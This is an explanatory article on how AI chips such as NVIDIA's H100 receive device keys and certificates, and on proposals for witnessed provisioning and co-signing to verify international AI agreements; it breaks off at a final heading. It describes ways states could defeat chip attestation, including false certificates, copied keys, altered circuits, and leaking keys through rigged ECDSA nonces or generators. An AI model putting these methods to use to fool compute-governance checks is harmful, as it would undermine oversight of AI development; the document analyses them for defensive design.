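# Witnessed key provisioning and multi-party signing of AI chip certificates

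## How an AI chip gets its key and certificate

In witnessed key provisioning, people from outside a chipmaker watch and record the factory steps that give a chip its secret key. In multi-party signing, the chipmaker and at least one other party sign the certificate for that key. Some researchers have proposed both as tools for verifying an agreement on artificial intelligence between rival states. Large AI models run on specialised chips, so a state that wants to know what its rival is doing with AI might start by finding out which chips the rival has and what software they run. Modern AI chips can report this over a network in a signed statement called an attestation. The statement is only as trustworthy as the key used to sign it, and today only the chipmaker vouches for that key.

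The example here is a single H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA sells for AI work. The H100 is older than the Blackwell generation but well documented, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same attestation procedure for both. Suppose this H100 is in a data centre in one state, and an official in a rival state wants to check it remotely.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

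The H100 holds a private key, a very large random number *d* that no one should know. The matching public key is a point *Q* on an elliptic curve, found by multiplying a fixed, public point *G* by *d*, so that *Q* = *dG*. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but no known method can feasibly compute *d* from *Q* on existing computers. According to the NVIDIA whitepaper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), each H100 has its own key pair of this type, on a 384-bit curve.

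A signature ties a message to the private key. In the common scheme ECDSA, which NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists for the components of its GB200 switch system, the signer first reduces the message to a short fingerprint *h*, known as a hash. The signer then picks a fresh random number *k*, takes *r* as the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*, and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*),

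with all the arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone who knows *Q* can compute *s*⁻¹(*hG* + *rQ*), which comes out as *kG* if the signer used *d*, and check that its horizontal coordinate is *r*. If someone changes one letter of the message, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the signer had the use of *d*. It carries no trace of where *d* was at the time, whether in a fuse inside a GPU, in a file on a laptop, or in both.

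The official still cannot tell whose public key she is looking at. For that she needs a device certificate, a signed document stating that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given type. A certificate authority signs it, and she can check the signature with the authority's public key. That key has its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that she has to accept from the start. Chipmakers use these chains of certificates so that the root key is rarely needed and can stay locked away, while the keys that sign for thousands of chips are kept near the production line. If one of those lower keys leaks, the authority above it can revoke it.

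An authority normally keeps its private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without releasing it. This makes the key hard to steal, but the HSM cannot verify that a chip exists, so anyone authorized to send it requests can get a valid signature on a certificate for any public key.

To start an attestation of the H100, the official's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU. The signed report must contain that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Much of what is publicly known about what happens inside the GPU comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper in which Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the system from patents, driver code and experiments on a working H100. When the GPU boots, code that no update can change loads and authenticates the first piece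 of firmware. The GPU then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from a secret in its fuses and hashes of specific firmware. The device key, which NVIDIA burned in at the factory, signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

The official's software then collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a root of its own. It verifies the signatures along the chain and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then checks the report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The software compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and the GPU fails if any of them doesn't match.

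If everything matches, the official has learned a good deal, but all of it depends on trusting NVIDIA, which holds the root key, answers revocation queries and issues the reference values.

### From wafer to shipment

Many other firms handle the chip before it can attest to anything. In *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, the process begins with a design team that writes code describing the chip's logic and turns it into a layout, a layered image of the circuits. For the H100 that team is NVIDIA's, but the process also depends on design software from outside vendors, building blocks from the foundry (the factory that makes the silicon) and often licensed components from third parties. The foundry then prints the layout onto wafers, layer by layer.

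Each wafer carries many copies of the GPU. Technicians test them on the wafer, cut it up, and mount each good piece in a package, which for the H100 also holds the memory. They test the packaged part again, and assemblers fit it to a board and into a server. Flashbots says as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. The buyers are mostly cloud providers. This account describes the industry in general and does not name the contractors NVIDIA uses for the H100.

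Provisioning, the factory steps that give a chip its device key and certificate, happens somewhere along this path. According to Nertney's one-sentence description of the H100's provisioning, NVIDIA burns the private key into fuses on each GPU (tiny elements that can be set once and never reset), keeps the public key, and destroys "all copies of these private keys" during manufacturing. An NVIDIA authority signs a device certificate for the public key. A customer can fetch that certificate from the GPU, or from an NVIDIA service that looks it up by an identifier embedded in the chip.

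Nertney's phrase about copies fits key injection better than on-chip generation. In key injection, which Flashbots describes as common practice, a machine outside the chip makes the key and writes it in. In on-chip generation, the chip makes its own key and never releases it, so there are no outside copies to destroy. This is an inference, since Nertney does not state which machine generates the key, in whose building it stands, or who confirms the destruction. For Blackwell, NVIDIA describes a signing key that is fused at manufacture and "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". This claim is about the finished GPU in a customer's server, and NVIDIA does not state there what the equipment on the production line handled.

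Gu and colleagues write that the key is burned in during "silicon manufacturing", which could mean at the wafer test or at a later step. If this happens before packaging, as in Flashbots' account, the chip already has its identity when any later firm handles it.

### NVIDIA's certificate hierarchy

NVIDIA's clearest description of who signs what covers the switch trays that connect GPUs in a GB200 system, rather than the GPUs themselves. Each tray has a security module (a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM) with its own signing key. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes the chain of authorities above that key, down to the factory. The H100 GPU's certificate chain, which Gu and colleagues extracted, has a similar structure.

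| Level | Security module in the switch tray (NVIDIA) | H100 GPU (Gu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's identity root authority, which signs its own certificate | Root certificate, also self-signed |
| Intermediate | Authority for TPM identities, held at NVIDIA's headquarters | Model certificate |
| Issuing authority | Provisioning authorities, with instances for each manufacturing facility | Provisioner certificate |
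| Device | Certificate for the module's attestation key, which signs reports directly | Device identity certificate, for the key in the fuses |
| Below the device | None | Attestation certificate, which the GPU's own device key signs |

The lowest authority in the switch tray's hierarchy, which certifies individual devices, belongs to the facility where NVIDIA provisions them. Internal NVIDIA services hold the root and intermediate keys. NVIDIA names these services but doesn't describe their hardware, though HSMs would be normal practice. The module also has a second key, used only for decryption, which the module's manufacturer certifies, so a company other than NVIDIA already vouches for one of this part's keys.

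The number of issuing authorities varies by product. For the VR NVL switch tray, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists one root, one intermediate and four issuing authorities, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. Each of the four has its own key, and the certificates they issue all chain to the same root.

Less is public about the GPUs. NVIDIA's download site for device certificates lists a root and two levels of intermediates, which matches the chain on the H100. The provisioner certificate has the same place in this chain as the facility authority has in the switch tray's. A reasonable guess is that NVIDIA keeps provisioner keys at the sites that handle its GPUs, but neither Nertney nor Gu and colleagues say so. They also don't say how many such keys there are or who operates the machines that hold them.

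These products also leave little room for anyone else's signature. The GB200 switch system has separate security chips that attest to the firmware of other parts, and according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, only NVIDIA can issue certificates for them. But the BlueField-3, a network chip, keeps the maker's certificate chain in one slot and lets customers install their own chains in others, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. So a device can carry a second chain within the protocol NVIDIA already uses, though this does not establish that NVIDIA's GPUs have spare slots.

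### Three ways to deceive the official

A false certificate is a validly signed certificate for a key that no genuine chip contains. Anyone who can obtain a signature from an issuing authority can produce one. That includes NVIDIA, an employee with access to a facility's signing machine, an intruder in the facility's network, and a government that can compel or bribe any of them. A rival of the United States would surely consider that NVIDIA is subject to American law.

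An ordinary computer with a false certificate can pose as an H100. It receives the official's random number, fills in the hashes that a healthy GPU would report, and signs the response. The hashes are not secret, since every verifier downloads them. The official would wrongly believe that a genuine H100 exists and is running approved software. Suppose a treaty allowed a state 10,000 H100s at a declared site. The state could use a few servers with false certificates to answer the official's checks for all 10,000, and run the real GPUs somewhere else.

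A copied key is a device key that someone also holds outside the chip. In this case the certificate is accurate and the GPU is real. If a machine outside the chip made the key, whoever controls that machine can keep a copy. Flashbots points out that even if the chip made its own key, someone in the supply chain may be able to extract it before the chip's protections are in place. The owner of the finished GPU could also try. NVIDIA does not claim to stop every such attempt, and Nertney lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package and probing inside technically hard and likely to ruin the silicon. That may deter a thief with one GPU, but it is less of an obstacle for a state that owns thousands and can do without some of them.

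The copy lets its holder sign reports in the GPU's name. On the H100, the device key signs the certificate for the attestation key, so the holder can also create a new attestation key and certify it. The real GPU could then be training a forbidden model while a laptop signed reports that it was idle, and the official would believe that those reports came from inside that H100 and described the software running there. Counting the GPUs at the site would not expose this, because every certificate would still match a real chip.

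An altered chip has a valid certificate, but its circuits differ from the agreed design. NVIDIA's designers, a supplier of design software or licensed components, or the foundry could make the change. Flashbots gives the example of extra logic that leaks private keys, which would make the chip a source of copied keys. Most designs are closed, so buyers have no blueprint to compare the chip with and must trust both the designer and the foundry.

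Attestation helps little against this. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) lists the measurements for the H100, which cover fuse settings, firmware, driver code and the state of the hardware after start-up. The list does not include the circuits themselves, and it is hard to see how it could, since those circuits take the measurements. An altered H100 could load exactly the approved firmware, return the right 64 hashes, and still contain a way around the restrictions the firmware is meant to enforce. The official, though right that the key is in a chip from NVIDIA's production line, would wrongly believe that the chip works as agreed.

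Nobody outside NVIDIA and its contractors currently has an assigned role in preventing any of this. A treaty body, an international organisation that would run inspections and signing, could send witnesses to the provisioning line to look for copied keys. It could also co-sign each device certificate, or hold a share in a threshold signature, which no single party can make alone. Either way, a false certificate would need its consent. Can outside witnesses and signers prevent false certificates and copied keys, and can they do anything about a chip whose circuits were wrong before they arrived?

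## What has been proposed for AI chips

The published proposals for AI chips are sketches. They describe in some detail who should be in the factory and what inspectors should check there, but they cover the device key in much less detail. The nearest thing to a co-signature is in a footnote. One researcher would prefer to avoid the need for mutually trusted chips.

### Inspectors in the factory

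In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) set out a plan for international oversight of production. A flexHEG device has a separate security chip, the guarantee processor, that monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both chips against tampering. A rival state would rely on statements from the guarantee processor rather than the GPU, so the guarantee processor's device key would matter most.

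An international body would oversee the factories, using its own staff, observers from member states, or both. Aarne and Petrie suggest security cameras and a continuous presence on site, for example one person from each major bloc. The factory would control access strictly and check its employees for links to intelligence agencies. Where feasible, its machines would produce only the agreed design, and would need authorization from the body's representative to make anything else. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, at a test facility chosen at random. Inspectors would also examine a small random sample much more closely. Each customer would get a random selection of chips, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

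To get altered chips into use, an attacker would have to tamper with the machines unnoticed, put a backdoor into particular batches, and rig the random assignment so that those batches reached a test facility the attacker also controlled. The final sample would then have to miss them. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. That seems right for altered chips, which inspectors can test and take apart, but it is much less convincing for copied keys. A processor whose key was copied at the factory has the right circuits and passes every test, because the copy is stored elsewhere. None of the listed measures covers the machine that makes the key or the authority that signs the certificate, and although the bloc's representative would be in the building, Aarne and Petrie don't give her anything to observe at that step.

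The plan calls for a registry of flexHEG devices, with random visits to check that the registered owner still has each device. These visits would do more against false certificates, although that is not their stated purpose. If a certificate had been issued for a device that did not exist, the owner could not show the device to an inspector.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want chip factories monitored mainly so that a treaty's parties know where the chips are. Their survey, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, recommends locating chips at some starting point and then tracking them. The starting point could be a state's own report, checked by inspectors, or the factory itself. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because those may be hard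 to detect and only a few firms make AI chips. If the chips are to report their own locations, someone must also make sure that they leave the factory with the right mechanism and enough protection against tampering. In a co-signing scheme, a treaty body could also use a count of the chips leaving the factory to work out how many certificates there should be.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes ways to confirm that chips match a disclosed design. It calls the state being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. The verifier could take apart a random sample of chips, oversee manufacturing, or do both. The paper describes all of this as technically ambitious.

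### The key and the certificate

The main problem, which Baker and colleagues state most directly, is that under a treaty the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user might all work together against the verifier because their government told them to. Hardware security researchers often assume that the manufacturer may be dishonest, but less often that the designer may be too. Several of the computer security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that such collusion differs from the threats they usually plan for.

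Baker and colleagues see two difficulties in managing keys when the chips' designer and manufacturer are untrusted. The parties need a secure way to generate the private keys in the chips' security modules, and they need to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates. The paper's appendix on hardware security recommends key revocation to address the abuse of firmware signing, but it offers no remedy for key generation. Revocation would be of little use there, because an authority can revoke a copied key only after learning that someone copied it, and a copy made secretly at the factory gives no warning.

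The footnote that comes close to proposing a co-signature addresses a different attack. A state could build a cluster in which most chips run the monitoring software that a treaty requires, while a few chips without it exchange data with the others and don't log it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the compliant chips check the other chips in the cluster, each of which would have to present "a separate certificate signed by the Verifier". A party other than the chipmaker would sign this certificate, but it would show that the chip runs the required protocol, not that its key is unique or that a witness saw where the key came from. The footnote does not describe what the verifier would examine before signing. If the verifier accepted any chip with a valid certificate from the chipmaker, it would also sign certificates for chips with false chipmaker certificates or copied keys.

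One of the jobs that NVIDIA now does alone is issuing reference values for firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce these values together, by emulating a compliant start-up in a protected computing environment that hides the prover's private code. They also warn against relying too heavily on open-source security modules, because even if everyone can read the design, the verifier has to confirm that the module controls the chip and isn't a decoy.

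*Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) requires multi-party approval for updates rather than certificates. The device accepts changes to its rules, or to the logic that checks them, only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorized the change. Presumably the processor would hold the stakeholders' public keys and check their signatures before installing an update. The same cryptography could protect device certificates, and it might be easier to enforce there, because an altered processor could skip the check on an update but not the check on its own certificate, which the official's software performs on her own machine.

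Petrie and Aarne also want to prevent anyone from falsifying a device's claims with a stolen key. They would store data confidentially inside the device and, for some uses, have the enclosure permanently disable the AI chip before an attacker could extract the keys. Scher and Thiergart likewise call protection of the private key the main security issue for chips that report their location, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. These precautions guard against theft from a finished device, but they would not help if someone had copied the key before the enclosure was closed.

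### Two processors, one from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie doubt that rival states would accept an existing commercial design, because chipmakers hurry to stay ahead of competitors and design against weaker attackers than a hostile state. Open-source projects could avoid some of these problems, but a subtle backdoor might survive public review. One of their examples is Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for a random number generator, the kind of component that would make a chip's key. People have suspected the National Security Agency of planting a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie prefer that the most suspicious states design the device together from the beginning and justify every choice to each other.

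If the states cannot work together that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor. The two processors would follow the same specification, and everything would pass through both. In one version, the device locks down if their outputs ever differ. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it believed the blocs were not colluding.

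Aarne and Petrie do not discuss keys here, but under their design two blocs could each sign their own certificates, and neither would need to send witnesses to the other's provisioning line. Suppose a device with processors from blocs A and B sits in a data centre in B, and an official from A accepts a report only if both processors have signed it. B can copy its own processor's key or issue false certificates for its own processors, but it cannot forge a report without the key in A's processor, which A created in its own factory. B has the same protection against A.

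The signatures could not match, however, because each depends on a different private key *d* and a fresh random number *k*. The device would have to compare the reports before the processors signed them. A's processor could then leak B's secrets by picking *k* so that each signature carried a few hidden bits of them, and comparing the reports would not reveal the leak.

There is also a physical risk, because A's processor is in B's building, where B could try to open it and extract the key. Both sides also need to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie would put it in an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps made of several nested enclosures from different blocs. The design therefore still needs a jointly trusted enclosure, though not a jointly trusted processor. They do not cover the technical details of connecting the processors. They think that raising the security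 overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price would not rule the design out. They expect the arrangement to work best with only two blocs.

A lock-down rule also lets either bloc's processor stop the device by giving a wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc alone make the processors that govern the other's AI chips, since it might use hidden flaws to restrict those chips. They are more hopeful about swapping enclosures, with each bloc building the protection around the other's chips.

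None of this makes the GPU itself trustworthy, so Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip, possibly in a modified network card. The processor could then check the GPU's work without relying on the GPU's own reports.

### Doing without trusted chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya recommends that the field give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust, mainly because nobody can prove that a complex chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have shown that a foundry can sabotage a chip by changing its doping, the small amounts of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuits and doesn't change the layout, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to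 nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

Cankaya also wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months on the AI chips they already have, while new hardware takes years. Rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial vendor to resist its own government. For these reasons, Cankaya does not rely on hardware signing keys as the only defence against counterfeits.

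The proposed system monitors the network links into and out of groups of AI servers. Network taps copy the traffic and compute hashes of it. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the prover and verifier receive the same signal. The prover, which has kept the original traffic, recomputes the hashes to check that the tap sent nothing else. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must load the matching data onto computers in an isolated room inside its data centre. The room holds at least three separate systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the AI computation and checks whether it followed the rules, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

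The only parts that both sides have to trust, such as the fibre splitters, contain no digital logic. In the simplest kind of splitter, glass touches glass, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. Only one party has to trust each processor, and that party has to make it domestically. Cankaya also cites *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford design that applies the same idea to the tap. Processors from parties that distrust each other check one another's hashes.

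Cankaya's system still uses some device keys, because the taps sign their hashes. But a state that makes its own taps can also install their keys without foreign witnesses.

In exchange, the system depends heavily on physical security. Someone must monitor who enters the data centre and what they touch, guard the perimeter and the tap cabling, and look for radio or acoustic signals that might carry data past the taps. This must continue at every monitored site for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas witnesses to provisioning would work at a few factories. The system also covers only data centres the verifier knows about, so the parties would still need a way to track chips.

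Cankaya acknowledges that the draft does not specify how to install the taps securely, and that nobody has yet built one of its components, a filter hardwired to remove hidden messages from network traffic. It is also unclear what should happen when the computers disagree. A mismatch could be an attempt to cheat, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses too many, cheating can pass as a malfunction. The same problem would arise each time Aarne and Petrie's paired processors locked down.

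### What each proposal covers

| Proposal | Who witnesses | Who signs | Which chips | What is left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production oversight (Aarne and Petrie) | Staff of an international body, for example one person per major bloc | Not stated for certificates | Guarantee processors for AI chips | Who makes the device key, and what the staff would see of it |
| Paired processors (Aarne and Petrie) | Not stated; by inference, no need for witnesses from the other bloc | Not stated; by inference, each bloc for its own processor | Two security processors per device | How the device compares outputs, and who builds the shared enclosure |
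| On-chip verification (Baker and colleagues) | Overseers of manufacturing, as one option | The verifier, for a separate certificate about the protocol | AI chips with built-in security features | How to generate keys securely, and what the verifier checks before signing |
| Chip tracking (Scher and Thiergart, summary) | Monitors at chip factories, inspectors at data centres | Not stated | New chips that report their location; existing chips through inspection | How the private key gets into the chip |
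| Network taps (Cankaya) | Inspectors and guards at data centres | The taps, for hashes of traffic | Existing AI chips at monitored sites | How to install the taps securely, and how to settle a mismatch |

The support these papers mention is for research and does not commit any government or chipmaker to provision keys jointly or accept a co-signature. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder, commissioned the flexHEG series. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

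Witnessed provisioning also cannot cover the keys of H100s already in service, because NVIDIA created them without witnesses. Cankaya's system avoids this problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers built the guarantee processor into their AI chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of active work to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Adding a separate processor to existing AI chips would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily, and it might need extra security in the supply chain. The added processor would have a new key, which witnesses could watch the factory create.

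## Giving a chip its key in front of witnesses

The witnesses would see different things depending on which machine makes the key. A key can be injected into the chip, generated on the chip by a random number generator, or derived by the chip from tiny physical differences that no factory can control. The fullest public accounts of provisioning cover OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security hardware. Applying them to an AI chip requires inference, but any factory would face much the same problems.

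### The equipment on the line

In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, a tester holds the packaged chip and exchanges signals with it. The tester connects over a local network to a provisioning appliance, a server with an HSM attached. The appliance connects to two cloud services. One authenticates the appliance and sends it the secrets it needs for signing certificates. The other keeps a registry of certificates, including those the chipmaker has revoked. OpenTitan does not rely on the foundry, or on the contractor that packages and tests the chips, to keep secrets. On the factory floor, only the appliance and the chip may hold them.

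The chip arrives locked. At the wafer test, the factory programmed an identifier and password-like tokens into its fuses. The tester reads the identifier, gets the matching tokens from the appliance and unlocks the chip. It then loads the provisioning software, which the chip runs only if the signature matches a public key in its read-only memory.

The appliance needs to know that a real chip is in the socket, but the chip has no certificate yet. OpenTitan solves this with a secret that the chip and the appliance already share. The chip uses the secret to compute a short authentication code over its message. The appliance repeats the computation and rejects the message if the codes differ. OpenTitan does not publish how the two come to share this secret, and it assumes that the foundry will not collude with the test contractor to attack the method. A treaty cannot rely on that assumption,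 because a government could order both companies to cooperate, as Baker and colleagues warned. Anyone who obtained the secret could make a laptop pass for a chip, and the appliance would issue a false certificate.

### Key injection

In OpenTitan's injection process, the chip makes a temporary key pair and sends out the public key with its identifier and authentication code. The appliance checks the code, generates the chip's permanent secrets and a device certificate, and encrypts both so that only the temporary private key can decrypt them. The tester passes the encrypted package to the chip. The chip checks that the package came from an approved appliance, writes the secrets into its fuses and flash memory, and later erases the temporary key. Finally, the chip derives its device key pair from the secrets and compares its public key with the one in the certificate.

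A person who recorded everything on the tester's cable would have only encrypted data, but the appliance handles every secret unencrypted. A witness can see the server, the HSM, the cables and the number of chips that pass through, but not whether the server also wrote each secret to a hidden file.

Disconnecting the server from outside networks gives only limited protection, because the server could generate its supposedly random secrets from a starting value that the chipmaker recorded in advance. The chipmaker could then recompute every key at its headquarters, even though nothing secret had left the factory.

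The certificates themselves could also carry the keys out. In the ECDSA signing equation, let *d* now be the authority's private key. Anyone who knows *d* can solve the equation for the random number *k*,

*k* = *s*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*)

and read *k* off any certificate. A sabotaged appliance could therefore use an encrypted copy of the new device key as *k*. The certificate would be valid, and the factory would have to release it. If the chipmaker had kept a backup of the authority's key, it could recover *k* and decrypt the device key.

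Injection can also spread copies of a key across several companies. For a signature scheme called EPID, Intel offers other device makers private keys that a subsidiary generates in bulk, and the device makers fuse one into each device. At least for a while, copies exist at two companies and on whatever carries the keys between them. A witness at the device maker's factory would arrive too late to see the keys being created.

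### A secret that Intel keeps

Some chipmakers keep a copy of a chip's key on purpose. Intel's SGX technology isolates a program in a protected area called an enclave and attests to the software inside. According to *SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX attestation, each processor leaves the factory with a seal key and a provisioning key burned into it. Intel generates the provisioning secret at its own key generation facility and stores it to identify the processor later.

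The stored secret matters for attestation. The Fedora Project describes an SGX enclave that uses the processor's fused secrets to derive a key "known only to the enclave and Intel", which the enclave needs to obtain a certificate. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the signing key available to this enclave, which signs proofs that attestation keys were created on genuine hardware. Together, these sources suggest that Intel could compute the signing key and vouch for an attestation key on an ordinary computer, although neither says so. Every processor would leave such a production line with a copied key even if a witness saw the procedure followed perfectly.

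Intel says that it does not keep the seal key, but accounts differ on where the key comes from. *SinClave* states that the processor generates it. An Intel support article says that the key is randomly generated during manufacturing, and that Intel then burns it into the fuses and removes all traces of it from its systems, which implies that the key was on those systems. When a forum user, essencejay, asked how the key could stay private from Intel given that Intel makes the processors, Intel's support staff replied that it was "burned in the processor and nowhere else". That may well be true, but the finished processor's behavior cannot confirm it. A witness on the production line could at least establish which machine makes the key.

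One practical reason for a manufacturer to keep a copy of a chip's secret is that firmware updates can change the signing key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's server processors derive their attestation key from the firmware version and secrets in the fuses. After an update the processor has a new key, and AMD has to issue a certificate for it even though the processor left the factory long ago. AMD could do this if it had kept the secrets, or if the processor sent in its new public key. AMD does keep the seeds for another type of key, which cloud providers can use to hide which processor signed a report.

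The H100 does not need this arrangement, because its device key stays the same and signs a certificate for each new attestation key. A treaty could therefore forbid the chipmaker from keeping any device secrets, and firmware updates would still be possible.

### On-chip generation

OpenTitan's other process starts the same way, but the chip then draws its secrets from an entropy source, a circuit that turns physical noise into random numbers. The chip writes the secrets into its fuses and flash memory and locks the fuses. It exports only the public key, its identifier and an authentication code. The appliance checks the code, signs a certificate and sends it back for the chip to install. The appliance never receives the chip's secrets, so it cannot store them or hide them in a certificate.

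The circuitry needed to generate a key on the chip should not be much of an obstacle. In *WEPWAWET-CORE*, El-Hadedy and Hwu (2026) built a signing engine for satellites that generates its key on the chip and keeps it out of the main processor's reach. The noise source used 112 of the full design's roughly 45,000 lookup tables (small blocks of logic). Two of these units, with keys certified from the ground, exchanged 3,575 signed messages and accepted all of them. This was a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, and the attacks they tried came from the processor on the same board, which is a much weaker attacker than a foundry that can change the circuits.

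Flashbots proposes a way to stop anyone from reading the secrets before the chip's test access closes. The key's storage would be wired so that only the random number generator can write to it, and only after every other way of reading the generator has been turned off. A witness on the production line could not confirm this wiring, but someone who inspected the silicon might be able to.

A key can also leak long after its witnessed provisioning. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the root secret from an older generation of AMD processors, which let them forge reports for any firmware version.

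A rigged generator is harder to deal with. Suppose the designer replaced the noise source with a circuit that encrypts the chip's serial number under a secret the designer knows. The output would look random, but the designer could recompute every key from a list of serial numbers. Flashbots considers it an advantage of random number generators that a verifier can sample their outputs and check the distribution. That test would catch a broken generator but not this rigged one.

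A log of all the public keys would catch some bad generators, because it would show which chips had identical keys. If *n* chips draw from *N* equally likely keys, the expected number of matching pairs is about *n*²/(2*N*), or about 116 for a million chips and 2³² possible keys. With 2⁵⁰ possible keys, the chance of even one match is less than 1 in 2,000, yet a state with a few thousand GPUs could try every key. The rigged circuit in the example would produce no matches. Random numbers from outside the chip could help here, if the chip really used them.

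Caliptra shows how hard it can be to tell which method a factory uses. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the factory writes a seed into a 64-byte fuse field, and the chip derives its device key from it. The guide uses the word "injected" for this step, but the tester also starts a routine in Caliptra's own core, and the guide does not state where the random numbers come from. If they come from the tester, the factory has had access to every seed. The two sides would have to settle this before any witness travelled to the site.

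### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on small, random variations in manufacturing. Even two transistors with the same design differ slightly. A PUF might compare many such pairs and take one bit from each, depending on which transistor is stronger. The chip doesn't have to store the resulting secret, because it can measure the same differences again whenever it needs the key.

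The measurements are slightly noisy, though, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. A common remedy is to store correction data, which need not be secret. In a toy version, the chip reads 10110 and picks either 00000 or 11111 at random. If it picks 11111, it stores 01001, which marks the positions where 11111 differs from the reading. If the chip later reads 10010, with one bit wrong, it flips the bits at the marked positions and gets 11011. This is closer to 11111 than to 00000, so the chip takes 11111 and flips the same positions to recover 10110. A real design uses longer codes and hashes the result into a key.

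The correction data reveals part of the reading. In the toy version, anyone who sees 01001 knows that the reading was either 10110 or 01001, so the five measured bits contain only one bit of secret. A PUF therefore needs many more unpredictable bits than the key it produces. According to Flashbots, a PUF's security depends on three claims: that it is unpredictable enough, that no factory can make two identical PUFs, and that any attempt to read the fine structure destroys the key. The last would be valuable once a chip was in a rival's data centre, where the owner might open it.

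When a chip derives its key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), in principle nobody ever holds a copy of the key. But the PUF's secret exists as soon as the foundry has made the chip, and anyone who can read the PUF through a test port can work out the key. The manufacturer has good reason to build such a port, because it needs to check whether the PUF gives stable readings. A witness could watch the tester send the command that records the correction data and then close the port, but she could not see whether someone had read the PUF at an earlier site, or whether the circuit measured physical differences at all.

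A random number generator lets the factory choose when to generate the key. Flashbots suggests waiting until someone verifies the chip or until the operator receives it, so that people who handle the chip earlier have no key to copy. The authority would then need another way to recognize a genuine chip, as OpenTitan's appliance does with its shared secret. Flashbots considers combining both methods the most promising design, since an attacker would have to compromise an additional key.

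### Proof of possession

A certificate authority commonly asks for proof of possession, a signature on the request made with the private key that matches the public key in it. This prevents someone from getting a certificate for another party's key and catches a public key that was corrupted in transit. In Caliptra's sequence, the chip produces a certificate signing request, which normally carries such a signature, and adds an authentication code. The tester forwards both to the HSM, which checks the code and signs the certificate. OpenTitan's appliance checks only the authentication code before it signs. The chip then compares its own key with the certificate and reports the result.

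A witness could make the proof stronger by supplying a fresh random number for the chip to sign, as the official does in an attestation. But a signature shows only that some device could use the private key, and that device could be the chip in the socket or a laptop behind the tester.

The proof can even give the key away. With *d* as the chip's private key again, the signing equation rearranges to

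*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*),

so anyone who can predict *k* for a single signature can compute the key. A chip could have a perfectly random device key and a rigged method for picking *k*. Its first signed request, which the witnesses would dutifully file in their records, would then hand the key to whoever had rigged it.

The witness can check whether the chip contains the key by moving the chip from the factory's socket to a reader she brought, inside a shielded box with no other connections. If the chip then signs a new random number correctly, it contains the key and its certificate is not false, though someone may still have a copy of the key elsewhere.

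### What a witness can check

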